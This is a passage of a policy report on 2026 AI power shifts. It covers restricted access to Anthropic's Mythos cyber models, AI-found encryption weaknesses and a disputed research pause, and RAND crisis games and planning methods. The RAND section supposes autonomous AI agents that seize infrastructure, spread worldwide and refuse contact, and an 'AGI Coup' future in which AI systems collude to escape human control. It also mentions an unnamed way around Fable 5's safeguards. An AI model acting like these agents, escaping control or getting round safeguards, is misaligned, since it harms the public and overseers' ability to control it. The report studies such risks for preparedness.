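Some sceptics had argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos. Epoch AI found that they were relying partly on scores from an early version of Mythos and on tests where both models scored close to the maximum. Epoch estimated that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of trend. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz considered Mythos roughly what one should expect from a larger model after that much time. On this view, the surprise was that Anthropic could build larger models again.

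Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos was a leap in finding software flaws. Across 21 large organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing had paid for an enormous search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The best evidence for this comes from curl, a widely used software tool that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Its main advantage may be that it judges which flaws are serious and reports fewer false ones, which saves a lot of human work.

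### Who had access, and who decided

In April, Anthropic alone chose who could use the model. No law required it to withhold the model or share it with anyone. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said Anthropic had agreed to wait "until our officials have figured everything out", but the company presented the restriction as its own plan. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the most striking thing was how much everyone depended on a few private actors who do not answer to the public.

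| Organisation | Access to Mythos models in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Glasswing's launch partners | From April or earlier |
| UK AI Security Institute | Testing by mid-April |
| US National Security Agency | Using it by 21 April |
| CISA | None as of 21 April |
| Germany's cyber security agency | In talks in April, but unable to test |
| EU cyber security agency (ENISA) | Offered around 1 June, testing by September |

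Europe did badly. Politico asked eight national cyber security agencies about Mythos, and only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* quotes Laura Caroli, who helped draft the EU's AI Act, as saying that the EU had little power over Anthropic because the company had not put the model on the market. Anthropic's caution therefore limited what European law could make it disclose. The Decoder mainly blames a lack of expertise. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff and had tested at least 16 models, while the EU's AI Office had been struggling to fill key posts.

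In late April, the US government opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more companies, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that computing power was not a constraint. By 2 June, after working with the government, Anthropic was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

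On 9 June, nine weeks after calling Mythos too dangerous to release, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards meant to block its use for hacking. It also gave a small group of trusted users Claude Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards lifted. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone.

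The department gave no detailed reason. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It had seen the method find only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models but wanted them to do so through a fair and transparent legal process. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as an unprecedented use of export-control law, which normally governs transfers of sensitive technology, to decide who may use a model.

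The US government lifted the order on 30 June. Mythos 5 returned first to American organisations that the government had approved, while ENISA, which had been about to join Project Glasswing when the order came, was still waiting. In under ten weeks, Anthropic had gone from deciding alone who could use the most capable cyber models to sharing that control with the US government. Fortune (2026) reported new calls in Europe for "sovereign AI", meaning models and computing that no foreign government can switch off. The think-tank CEPS (2026) complained that the EU had spent weeks petitioning a private American company to see a threat to its own infrastructure, only for Washington to block access overnight.

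### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By early June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged that the hard part was now confirming each flaw, telling the maintainers, writing a fix and getting users to install it. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

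In the same post, dated 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. It released Fable 5 a week later. The company later said that it and outside testers, including the US government and the British institute, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. Anyone who had planned their repairs around the 2 June post still had much less time than they thought.

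In June Epoch AI expected the count of recorded flaws to keep growing, because flaws take time to enter the public record after someone finds them. More recorded flaws need not mean more attacks, since defenders can repair a flaw once they know about it. But if attackers exploited the same share of serious flaws as before, a 262 per cent increase would mean they exploited about 3.6 times as many.

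Many Glasswing partners were also using Mythos to write repairs, and Anthropic was discussing with other organisations how to review and repair far more flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Attackers can exploit an unrepaired flaw if their own models can find it, so the head start Anthropic gave defenders helped only to the extent that they repaired flaws before similar models spread.

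### A failure of foresight or a warning that worked

Many officials did not expect Mythos. John Williams, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, said that these tools had "moved a lot faster than many expected". But the evidence had been public for months, and a finance ministry that followed it could have expected such a model by the end of the year. Mowshowitz says that people had warned officials, who refused to believe them. If so, the officials disregarded a forecast that was roughly right.

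The warning can also count as a success. Anthropic told senior American officials weeks ahead and kept the model from the public, and banks began testing their systems before criminals had anything comparable. By 1 June, Reuters' *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access* (2026) was reporting that fears of attacks "now seem overstated". It is hard to know how much the restriction contributed to that. GPT-5.5 also came out without a catastrophe, so the danger may have been smaller than Anthropic feared, or attackers may have been slow to adopt the new models.

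Officials also had to decide whether to believe a company that benefits when its product is seen as powerful. One official accused Anthropic of "fear tactics". CP24 (2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead on AI and a frequent critic of the company, asked whether this was another "Chicken Little routine" but concluded that the cyber threat was real. The British tests were more useful than either opinion because they gave other governments a reason independent of Anthropic to take the claim seriously.

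The warning in April seems to have mostly worked for the United States and Britain. The response seems to have failed in most other countries, though more because their governments lacked access than because they failed to predict what was coming. In both cases much depended on which company built the model first, and officials at the Washington meetings knew that a company in a hostile country would not have called the US Treasury beforehand.

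Specialists and a few officials saw the shift coming, but nobody knew its size well. Even in June, Epoch AI could not say how much better Mythos was at finding flaws. People knew who would benefit first only because Anthropic had picked them. It is still unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more over several years.

Anthropic could refuse access to Mythos because the model ran on computers that the company or its cloud partners controlled, and the June order showed that the US government could force it to do so. Neither could block access to a rival model that anyone can download. Anthropic restricted access before any public release, but the slower work of repairing software was still unfinished when Fable 5 came out. This mixed record fits the weak form of the claim, and most of the failures came from ordinary gaps such as unfilled posts, agencies without access and repairs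 that lagged behind the discovery of flaws.

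## The encryption weaknesses that AI found in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview found flaws in software, which programmers can repair one at a time. Later in 2026, AI models that companies had not yet released found weaknesses in the mathematics that keeps internet traffic secret. Those weaknesses can't be repaired, so users of the affected methods have to switch to new ones. The companies told the US government about the weaknesses months before the public learned of them. Of the nine cases, this one comes closest to a government learning of a power shift before it happened.

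### What public-key encryption protects

Two people can scramble their messages with a secret key if they have agreed on one beforehand, but a shopper and an online shop usually haven't. Public-key encryption solves this by giving the shop two keys. The shop publishes one, which anyone can use to scramble a message, and keeps the other private, because only that key can unscramble the message. A related method, the digital signature, lets a software company mark an update with its private key, so any computer can check with the public key that the update is genuine.

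The cryptographer Ben-Sasson (2026) explains in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* that the padlock in a web browser means this kind of cryptography is at work. Cryptography also protects phone calls, cars and city power grids, according to Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

Each pair of keys depends on a calculation that is easy in one direction and very hard in the other. RSA, one of the two main systems, uses multiplication. Anyone can multiply 53 by 61 and get 3,233, but finding the two factors of 3,233 takes trial and error. In the 3,072-bit version of RSA, the number has about 925 digits, and no publicly known method could factor it on ordinary computers in a useful time. The other main system uses points on an elliptic curve and needs much shorter keys. Nobody has proved that either calculation is hard to reverse. Pimpale warned in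 *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (September 2026) that AI might find a way around such unproven assumptions.

A state that found a shortcut first could read messages between a rival's ministries, or forge signatures so that the rival's computers accepted malicious software. The advantage would last only until the rival switched to another method, so the state would have a strong reason to keep the shortcut secret. The security expert Soghoian (2026) notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the last American code-breaking successes known in detail date from the Second World War, although the National Security Agency (NSA) claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the country. Pruet and colleagues had worried about this kind of discovery, which a state could make in a small data centre without its rivals noticing.

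Governments were already replacing RSA and elliptic curves because a large enough quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could break both. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* defines the term as a family of methods designed to withstand such a machine. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to finish switching to these methods by 2035. The most important systems had to switch by 2030 for exchanging keys and by 2031 for signatures, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

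### From private reports to a public warning

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the private talks began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models, that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

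On 2 December the NSA publicly urged everyone who runs systems holding classified information to speed up the switch to post-quantum cryptography. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, backed the call the same day. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, which confirmed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses had always existed and posed no immediate threat to the public. The new post-quantum standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) rest on different mathematics and do not have these weaknesses.

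Neither the companies nor the government have said which methods are weaker, by how much, or how and exactly when the researchers found out. Soghoian understands that the people who know have sworn secrecy, so outsiders have had to work from clues. The NSA told operators to remove several methods but allowed 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that RSA was at risk too. But Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA did not claim that anyone had weakened the methods on its list, none of which it approves for national security systems. Valsorda's inference is plausible but far from certain.

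The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that one of these curves was "broken", but cryptographers use that word even for attacks that are too slow to carry out. The best publicly known attack on a 256-bit curve takes roughly 2^128 steps. Cryptographers would call the curve broken if someone found an attack that took 2^100 steps, yet a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to finish it. The same machine would finish a 2^80-step attack in two weeks. Without knowing how many steps the reported attack takes, nobody can tell whether it is a practical threat or only of theoretical interest.

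Some of the alarm came from separate research that Anthropic published on 30 November on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. The company wrote that its results had no practical consequences for today's systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". NIST (2026) assessed the research and said it remained confident in the standards. Still, AI has now found weaknesses in the old methods and raised doubts about the new ones, so engineers should probably build systems that can switch methods again.

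### How long a secret has to last

The NSA took part in two announcements on 2 December that differed sharply in tone. In its own notice, quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the agency described the discoveries and quantum computing together as "a significant threat" and warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later. In a joint statement, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director praised American leadership at length and judged that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

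Many people did not know which to believe. The announcement set off a sharp fall in the price of bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News. The owners of four bitcoin wallets untouched since the currency's first year moved 50 bitcoins each to safer addresses. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to switch quickly.

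Both announcements could be right. Mosca's inequality, proposed by the cryptographer Michele Mosca, tests whether an organisation is switching to new encryption fast enough. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years the switch will take, and z the number of years until someone can break the old code. If x + y is greater than z, someone will be able to read some of the data while it still needs to be secret.

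Suppose migration takes 5 years, secrets must last 10 years, and someone breaks the code in year 7. A message sent just before the migration ends, in year 5, has to stay secret until year 15. A spy who recorded it can read it from year 7, which is 8 years too early (5 + 10 − 7). A code that will hold for seven years is therefore already a serious problem for a defence ministry, though it poses no immediate threat to someone shopping online.

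Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their migration to take several more years, but they now plan to finish it by the middle of 2027 and to switch their most critical systems sooner. The table shows how long spies could read information that must stay secret for ten years, depending on how long the migration takes and when someone breaks the encryption.

| Time to finish migration | Exposure if broken in 7 years | Exposure if broken in 2 years |
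|---|---|---|
| 9 years (final US government deadline) | 12 years | 17 years |
| 5 years | 8 years | 13 years |
| Half a year (the two companies' new plan) | 3.5 years | 8.5 years |
| None (everyone switches today) | 3 years | 8 years |

Cutting the migration from five years to half a year removes more than half of the exposure in the first column. But if AI also cuts the time until the encryption is broken from seven years to two, the exposure is 8.5 years, slightly longer than under the original timeline. The last row covers traffic that spies have already recorded. A message they copied yesterday may still need to stay secret for nearly ten years, and new encryption cannot protect that copy. The companies' plan also covers only their own systems, so it does not protect a bank or foreign ministry that migrates slowly.

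Signatures are easier to protect. A forged signature works only on a computer that still accepts the old method, so an organisation is safe from forgery if it finishes switching before anyone breaks that method. If switching took five years and the break came in seven, the organisation would have two years to spare.

Governments cannot simply order everyone to switch at once. Soghoian warns that a rushed migration would cost far more than a planned one and could knock important systems out of service. Governments also have to guess when the old encryption will break. NIST has called for a new assessment of how long it will remain adequate, but outside experts will struggle to help while the government and the companies withhold the findings.

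### The disputed pause

Governments can also try to delay the breaking of encryption. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this line of research, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. The two unnamed sources in the Geo News story said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused at the NSA's request. One said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and both said Google's had nearly stopped in November.

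The NSA was also considering tighter rules, the same people said. Staff at AI companies would need security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, and the agency would get the first look at any significant code-breaking result. The government might then classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and bar them from seeing it.

VandeHei also makes the broader claim that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays them. He writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime, though he approves of it. He doesn't name the models or his sources. The Commerce Department's June order against two Anthropic models makes the claim easier to believe, but it was public and came from a different part of the government.

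On 8 December the NSA replied that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the statement, in which the agency also said it was working with the companies against foreign spies so that the companies could develop their technology "at full speed". The NSA did not address whether it had asked for a pause in cryptography. An agency could ask companies to stop work in one field and still believe it was not slowing technology in general.

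OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government had "correctly" decided that it should determine how companies handle such sensitive work. His remark makes more sense if officials had asked for something, so the request for a pause seems likely. The claim about rejected models needs more evidence.

### Goldwasser's case against slowing down

The best-known critic of slowing the research is Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. She supports careful disclosure but argues that testing makes cryptography stronger (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). People trust an encryption method because many experts have tried to break it and failed. If researchers stop trying, users are no safer and learn about weaknesses later. She also argues that nobody can assume such discoveries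 will stay inside one country or a few companies, so a pause would not stop adversaries from making them. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement, though both have an interest in continuing their work.

The discoveries support her second point. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third group with similar models could probably do the same. One of the people behind the Geo News story said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If the gap in code-breaking is about the same, the pause has used up almost two-thirds of it. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", and the US government tried and failed to control many encryption programs in the 1990s.

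A serious counterargument is that a discovery can be stolen only after someone has made it, and an attack method may fit in a short document. Once defenders know that they must switch, a faster attack helps them much less than it would help a thief. Goldwasser's argument is therefore strong for research that looks for weaknesses but weaker for research that turns a known weakness into a working attack. Even research of that kind has some defensive value, because it shows defenders how much time they have left.

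### A warning that depended on the companies

The US government knew of the danger in advance because American companies chose to report it. Officials had planned for quantum computers, and the companies' progress was faster than expected. Other governments learned later. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NSA told Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Most other governments seem to have had only the public warning. If a laboratory in a rival state had found the weaknesses, it would probably have told only its own government or nobody.

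Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them. The British centre's technical chief called the discovery "new", but this is weak evidence that the NSA didn't know, because a code-breaking agency might not tell even a close ally. If the NSA did know, it could have prevented a rushed migration by disclosing the weaknesses years ago.

The public does not know how much power could shift, and US officials may have only a rough idea. Who benefits depends on who exploits the weaknesses before others switch to safer encryption. The NSA breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, so a right to see every finding first would give it an advantage over foreign governments and a reason to delay warning them.

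Governments did have a means of control, partly by luck. Cryptographers had spent years designing replacement encryption because of quantum computers, and the replacements also avoid the weaknesses that AI found. Governments that had prepared for quantum computers were therefore better placed to deal with those weaknesses, which counts against the strong form of the claim.

Whether organisations act in time will depend on what they are protecting. Signatures and short-lived data may be safe if organisations switch to new codes before anyone can carry out an attack. It is already too late to protect diplomatic cables and medical records that spies have copied, which will stay secret only if the old codes hold.

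## RAND's crisis exercises and planning for several futures

RAND has worked on two ways a government can prepare for AGI without trusting any forecast of it. The government can look for measures that would help in several different futures. For example, cryptographers designed post-quantum encryption to protect against quantum computers, but it turned out to protect against another danger too. The government can also rehearse the crises it fears, to find out what its officials would need.

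Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that the effects of AGI are so uncertain, and potentially so large, that the US government is unlikely to deal with them mainly through policies made in advance. They expect policy to develop through responses to crises and incidents, a premise they take from a 2025 paper by Joel Predd. If they are right, having plans for many kinds of crisis matters more than predicting which one will come.

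Events in 2026 mostly fit this premise, from the hurried meeting with bank chiefs over Claude Mythos Preview to the Commerce Department's June order against its successors. Chatham House, a London policy institute, finds that crises seldom create new kinds of governance and more often lead to rapid policy changes that use existing ones. It therefore recommends drafting treaties and other agreements before anyone needs them.

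However, contingency plans are useful only if a crisis leaves the government able to carry them out, so they cannot replace efforts to prevent the worst crises.

### How an exercise works

RAND calls its exercises "Day After AGI" games. Each lasts two hours and requires no preparation from the players:

1. Ten to sixteen players meet as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor.
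2. In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a crisis. They discuss what it means, consider options that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and recommend a course of action to the president.
3. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse. The players make new recommendations and reconsider their earlier ones. In some runs they also discuss what the government could have done beforehand.
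4. RAND's analysts compare notes from several runs of the same scenario. They look for the judgements on which the players' decisions depended, the capabilities the players wanted and the plans they wished they had.

The crises take place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. RAND used the same "Day After" format to study nuclear proliferation before adapting it to attacks on computer networks, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*. Around the time the first results were published, in October 2025, Rich Girven of RAND wrote that the team had completed 52 runs of nine AGI scenarios and that the goal was preparedness rather than prediction. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now reports hundreds of simulations.

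### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes what happened in six runs of a crisis exercise. The scenario begins with US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company announces that it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks for direct government support.

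The players could not tell whether to believe the technical claims. China's timetable made sense only if AGI was within reach, and the American company was asking for help based on its own announcement. The players also debated what was holding the companies back. Many wanted more investment and looser energy regulations, and some suggested giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

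The players also could not judge how much it would matter if China developed AGI first. Those who expected AGI to give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action, taken so quickly that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's. Those more concerned about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

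Some of this disagreement was about values, and no study would have resolved it. But the players also disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they defined AGI differently. A government could at least agree on a definition before a crisis and study how long an advantage from AGI would likely last.

Girven reports that across the six runs, players needed credible ways to check technical claims, a framework for dealing with the leading AI companies, rapid analysis of AI threats and the ability to act quickly. The US government had at least some of these in its 2026 talks with Anthropic and OpenAI about encryption, but only because the companies came forward.

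### Robot Insurgency

In this scenario, a cyberattack takes over self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, in the second turn, the government learns that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and they do not communicate with anyone.

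Smith and colleagues ran the scenario four times. In every run, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| AI agents acting alone | Cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks |

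The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, and blaming China in the first week would have antagonised a country whose help it needed in the second. The players therefore wanted a much faster way to trace AI-enabled attacks. They also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of essential services and military communications, isolating data centres that attackers might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

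In all four runs, players also wanted several capabilities that they thought the government lacked or had too little of:

- A way to shut down selected machines. Players did not know which machines were most vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. Private companies run most of the systems, and some of the robots would come from foreign manufacturers.
- A means of counterattacking the AI agents. Suggestions ranged from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.
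- Backups for essential services such as finance, food and health care.
- Cooperation with China against rogue AI, for which they suggested opening a private channel before a crisis.

Some of these, such as shutdown switches, would be hard to build. A machine that an attacker controls might ignore a remote command, so some players thought manufacturers would have to build switches physically into their products. Players in two runs raised concerns about security and civil rights. A remote switch in every vehicle would also give future attackers a valuable target.

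Few of the necessary plans existed. Players thought the government had not worked out how to find infected systems, track them and turn them off. When they asked which infrastructure to disconnect, they had to start from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They had no rules of engagement for an enemy that operated mainly in computer networks, and they did not know its goals. In two runs they discussed what to tell the public but could not agree on whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves. Some thought the emergency might justify it, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

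RAND later applied the same format to biology. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises, with 119 participants in total, about a pandemic that begins with the accidental release of a virus designed by AI. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This would be a good investment even if AI never helped anyone design a virus, because it would also detect natural outbreaks.

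### What a few games can show

The exercises cannot show how likely these crises are. RAND's researchers wrote rogue AI agents into the story to study a loss of control. The centre's donors include philanthropists and foundations that fund work on AI risk, though RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

The players also differed from a typical cabinet. Analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled 33 of the 50 places in the four Robot Insurgency runs, and current or former government officials filled the other 17. In one run, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts. RAND invited people partly for their interest in AI, whereas a real Principals Committee would probably include some officials who had never thought much about it.

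Four runs are very few. Even if all four groups raise a point, one can be 95 per cent confident only that more than about 47 per cent of similar groups would raise it, since 0.47^4 is about 0.05. This calculation assumes that the groups were a random sample. Smith and colleagues also made small changes to the scenario between runs, and RAND's own analysts decided which issues had mattered most.

Players could ask for new capabilities without paying for them, so their requests are a weak guide to spending. Smith and colleagues suggest a better test, in which future players might start with the ability to trace the attack quickly. If those players still gave poor advice, faster tracing would be worth less than the first four groups believed.

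Another weakness is that no player represents China. The scenario's writers decide what China does, so the exercises provide little evidence of how a rival would react to an American decision. In Intelligence Rising, another series of games, teams play governments and technology companies racing to develop advanced AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on facilitators' experiences of 43 of these games over four years. They report that governments in the games tended to react slowly and that players sometimes broke their agreements.

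That makes the RAND players' hopes of working with China look less secure, because keeping a partner in an emergency is harder than wanting one. Intelligence Rising has its own weakness, since much of the evidence is the facilitators' impressions, and facilitators can influence how a game goes. But both series suggest that races are dangerous and that cooperation is hard to arrange once a crisis has started.

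The exercises do not test whether anyone can see a power shift coming, since the players learn from a briefing what has happened. Even then, they could not judge how large the shift was or who would gain. A government could build most of what they lacked, which supports the weak form of the claim. The hardest case for that view is the second turn of Robot Insurgency, when many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to agents that had already spread so widely. They concluded that the government had to prepare before such a crisis began.

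### Eight futures

A government can also test its plans on paper against several futures. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight, which differ in whether one actor leads AGI development or several compete closely, and in who gains power as a result.

| Result | Several developers | One leading developer |
|---|---|---|
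| The United States gains | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| Its adversaries gain | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| AGI development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In The New '90s, American companies build AGI in close partnership with their government. AI is better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the government takes direct control of its development instead of letting it spread. Other countries fall more than a year behind, perhaps because export controls keep China from getting enough chips. The United States uses AGI to speed up research in fields such as biology and materials, and decides who else may have it.

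In The Wild Frontier, those controls fail. Other producers learn to make advanced chips, and powerful models spread because developers publish them, thieves steal them or AGI is cheaper to build than expected. Companies, criminals and political radicals get access. Governments exhaust their resources dealing with many disruptions at once, and both the United States and its adversaries lose power.

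In Mushroom Cloud Computing, the controls work well enough to frighten China's leaders. They see the American lead growing, fear that a chip shortage will cripple their economy, and decide to act before they fall behind permanently, perhaps by threatening to take Taiwan by force. Pavel and colleagues compare this to Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941, but note that China, unlike Japan then, has nuclear weapons and close ties to the world economy. As in Mitre's warning about perceived capabilities, China might attack because of what its leaders believe about AGI, even if they are wrong.

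The same policy can therefore help the United States, achieve nothing or contribute to a war. Pavel and colleagues drew on assumption-based planning, a RAND method for identifying the assumptions a plan depends on and the signs that one is failing. A plan to stay ahead by restricting chips assumes that rivals cannot get them elsewhere, that a technical lead will turn into national power, that rivals will not respond with force and that developers can control what they build. The first assumption fails in the scenario called The Wild Frontier, and the third fails in Mushroom Cloud Computing. In The AGI Coup, AI systems work together to escape human control, so even a large lead does not help the country that built them.

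Pavel and colleagues chose these futures for their possible impact, not their probability, and refined them through 26 interviews, mainly with AI experts. They acknowledge that the interviewees' blind spots may have shaped the scenarios. All eight futures assume that AGI is possible and would transform the world. In Plateau, a scenario by the Centre for Future Generations, AI reaches technical limits and remains useful only for narrow tasks. A government that tested its plans only against RAND's eight futures would not learn how much money it might waste if AI fell short of expectations.

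### Choosing a policy without agreed probabilities

RAND researchers developed robust decision-making for cases of deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on how likely each future is. Without those probabilities, a government cannot calculate which policy has the best average result, so analysts look for one that does reasonably well across many futures. They test a proposed policy against a wide range of futures, identify the conditions in which it fails, revise it to reduce those failures, and test it again.

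One way to compare the results is minimax regret. A policy's regret in a given future is the difference between its score and the best score any available policy could have achieved there. The rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret across the futures is smallest.

The scores below are invented to show the method. They compare three policies under the three kinds of AI progress that Pruet and colleagues described: gradual, uneven and abrupt. "Wait" means doing nothing new until the evidence is clearer, "prepare" means paying for plans, backups and better monitoring, and "restrict" means limiting how powerful an AI system anyone may build. The numbers in brackets are regrets.

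| Policy | Gradual | Uneven | Abrupt | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 (0) | 4 (3) | −20 (23) | 23 |
| Prepare | 8 (2) | 7 (0) | −4 (7) | 7 |
| Restrict | 2 (8) | 4 (3) | 3 (0) | 8 |

If progress is abrupt, for example, restricting has the best available score, 3. Preparing scores −4, so its regret is 3 − (−4), or 7. That is preparing's largest regret in any future, and it is one point lower than restricting's largest regret.

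This margin is too narrow to be persuasive. If preparing scored −6 instead of −4 under abrupt progress, its largest regret would be 9, and restricting would rank first. No government could estimate the effects of an AGI policy that precisely. The case against waiting is much stronger, because waiting would rank first only if its score under abrupt progress rose from −20 to above −4.

Another flaw of minimax regret is that adding a losing policy can change which policy wins. Suppose a minister proposes a fourth policy, closing every AI company, which scores −10, −5 and 6. Its largest regret is 20, so it would never win. But it raises the best score under abrupt progress from 3 to 6, which increases the regret of preparing in that scenario from 7 to 10. Restricting then wins, with a largest regret of 8. An official who favoured restrictions could therefore get them selected by adding an extreme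 proposal that nobody wanted.

It is often more useful to ask how likely a future would have to be to change the decision. Suppose that gradual and uneven progress are equally likely if progress isn't abrupt. Preparing then has the best average score until the chance of abrupt progress exceeds about 39 per cent, and restricting does better above that. Changing the −4 to −6 lowers the threshold only to 33 per cent. Officials who put the chance of abrupt progress between 5 and 30 per cent could therefore agree to prepare without agreeing on the probability.

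Robust decision-making works best with a good model of the problem. RAND researchers have used it to plan water supplies, where engineers can simulate a river under thousands of combinations of rainfall and demand. Nobody has a comparable model of how AGI would affect world politics, so analysts would have to choose many of the scores by judgement. They could still use the method to find out which judgements matter, but it would not make those judgements reliable.

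In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AGI takes and on keeping its long-term options open, rather than on winning the race or slowing progress. Similarly, RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* considers which "no regret" investments would benefit societies whether or not a new risk appears. Strictly speaking, few policies have no regret. In the invented table, even preparing loses two points if progress turns out to be gradual.

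### Acting on an agreed sign

A government can begin with preparation and agree to introduce restrictions later if it sees a particular sign. For this to work, it has to decide in advance what to measure, what result will count, what action will follow and who must take it. If such a trigger worked perfectly in the invented example, the government would score 8, 7 and 3, and its largest regret would be only 2.

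The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported in January on a workshop, attended by two members of Congress, about warning signs of more general and autonomous AI and actions worth taking regardless. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how the federal government could better detect and prepare for urgent threats from AI.

False alarms can make a trigger worse than having none. Suppose the trigger detects 80 per cent of abrupt jumps but also goes off in 20 per cent of cases where progress is not abrupt, and the government never reverses the restrictions. With the invented scores, a correct alarm gains 7 points and a false one loses 4.5 on average. If abrupt progress has a 10 per cent chance, the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.8 × 7 = 0.56 and the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.2 × 4.5 = 0.81, so the government would do better to keep preparing and ignore the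 alarm.

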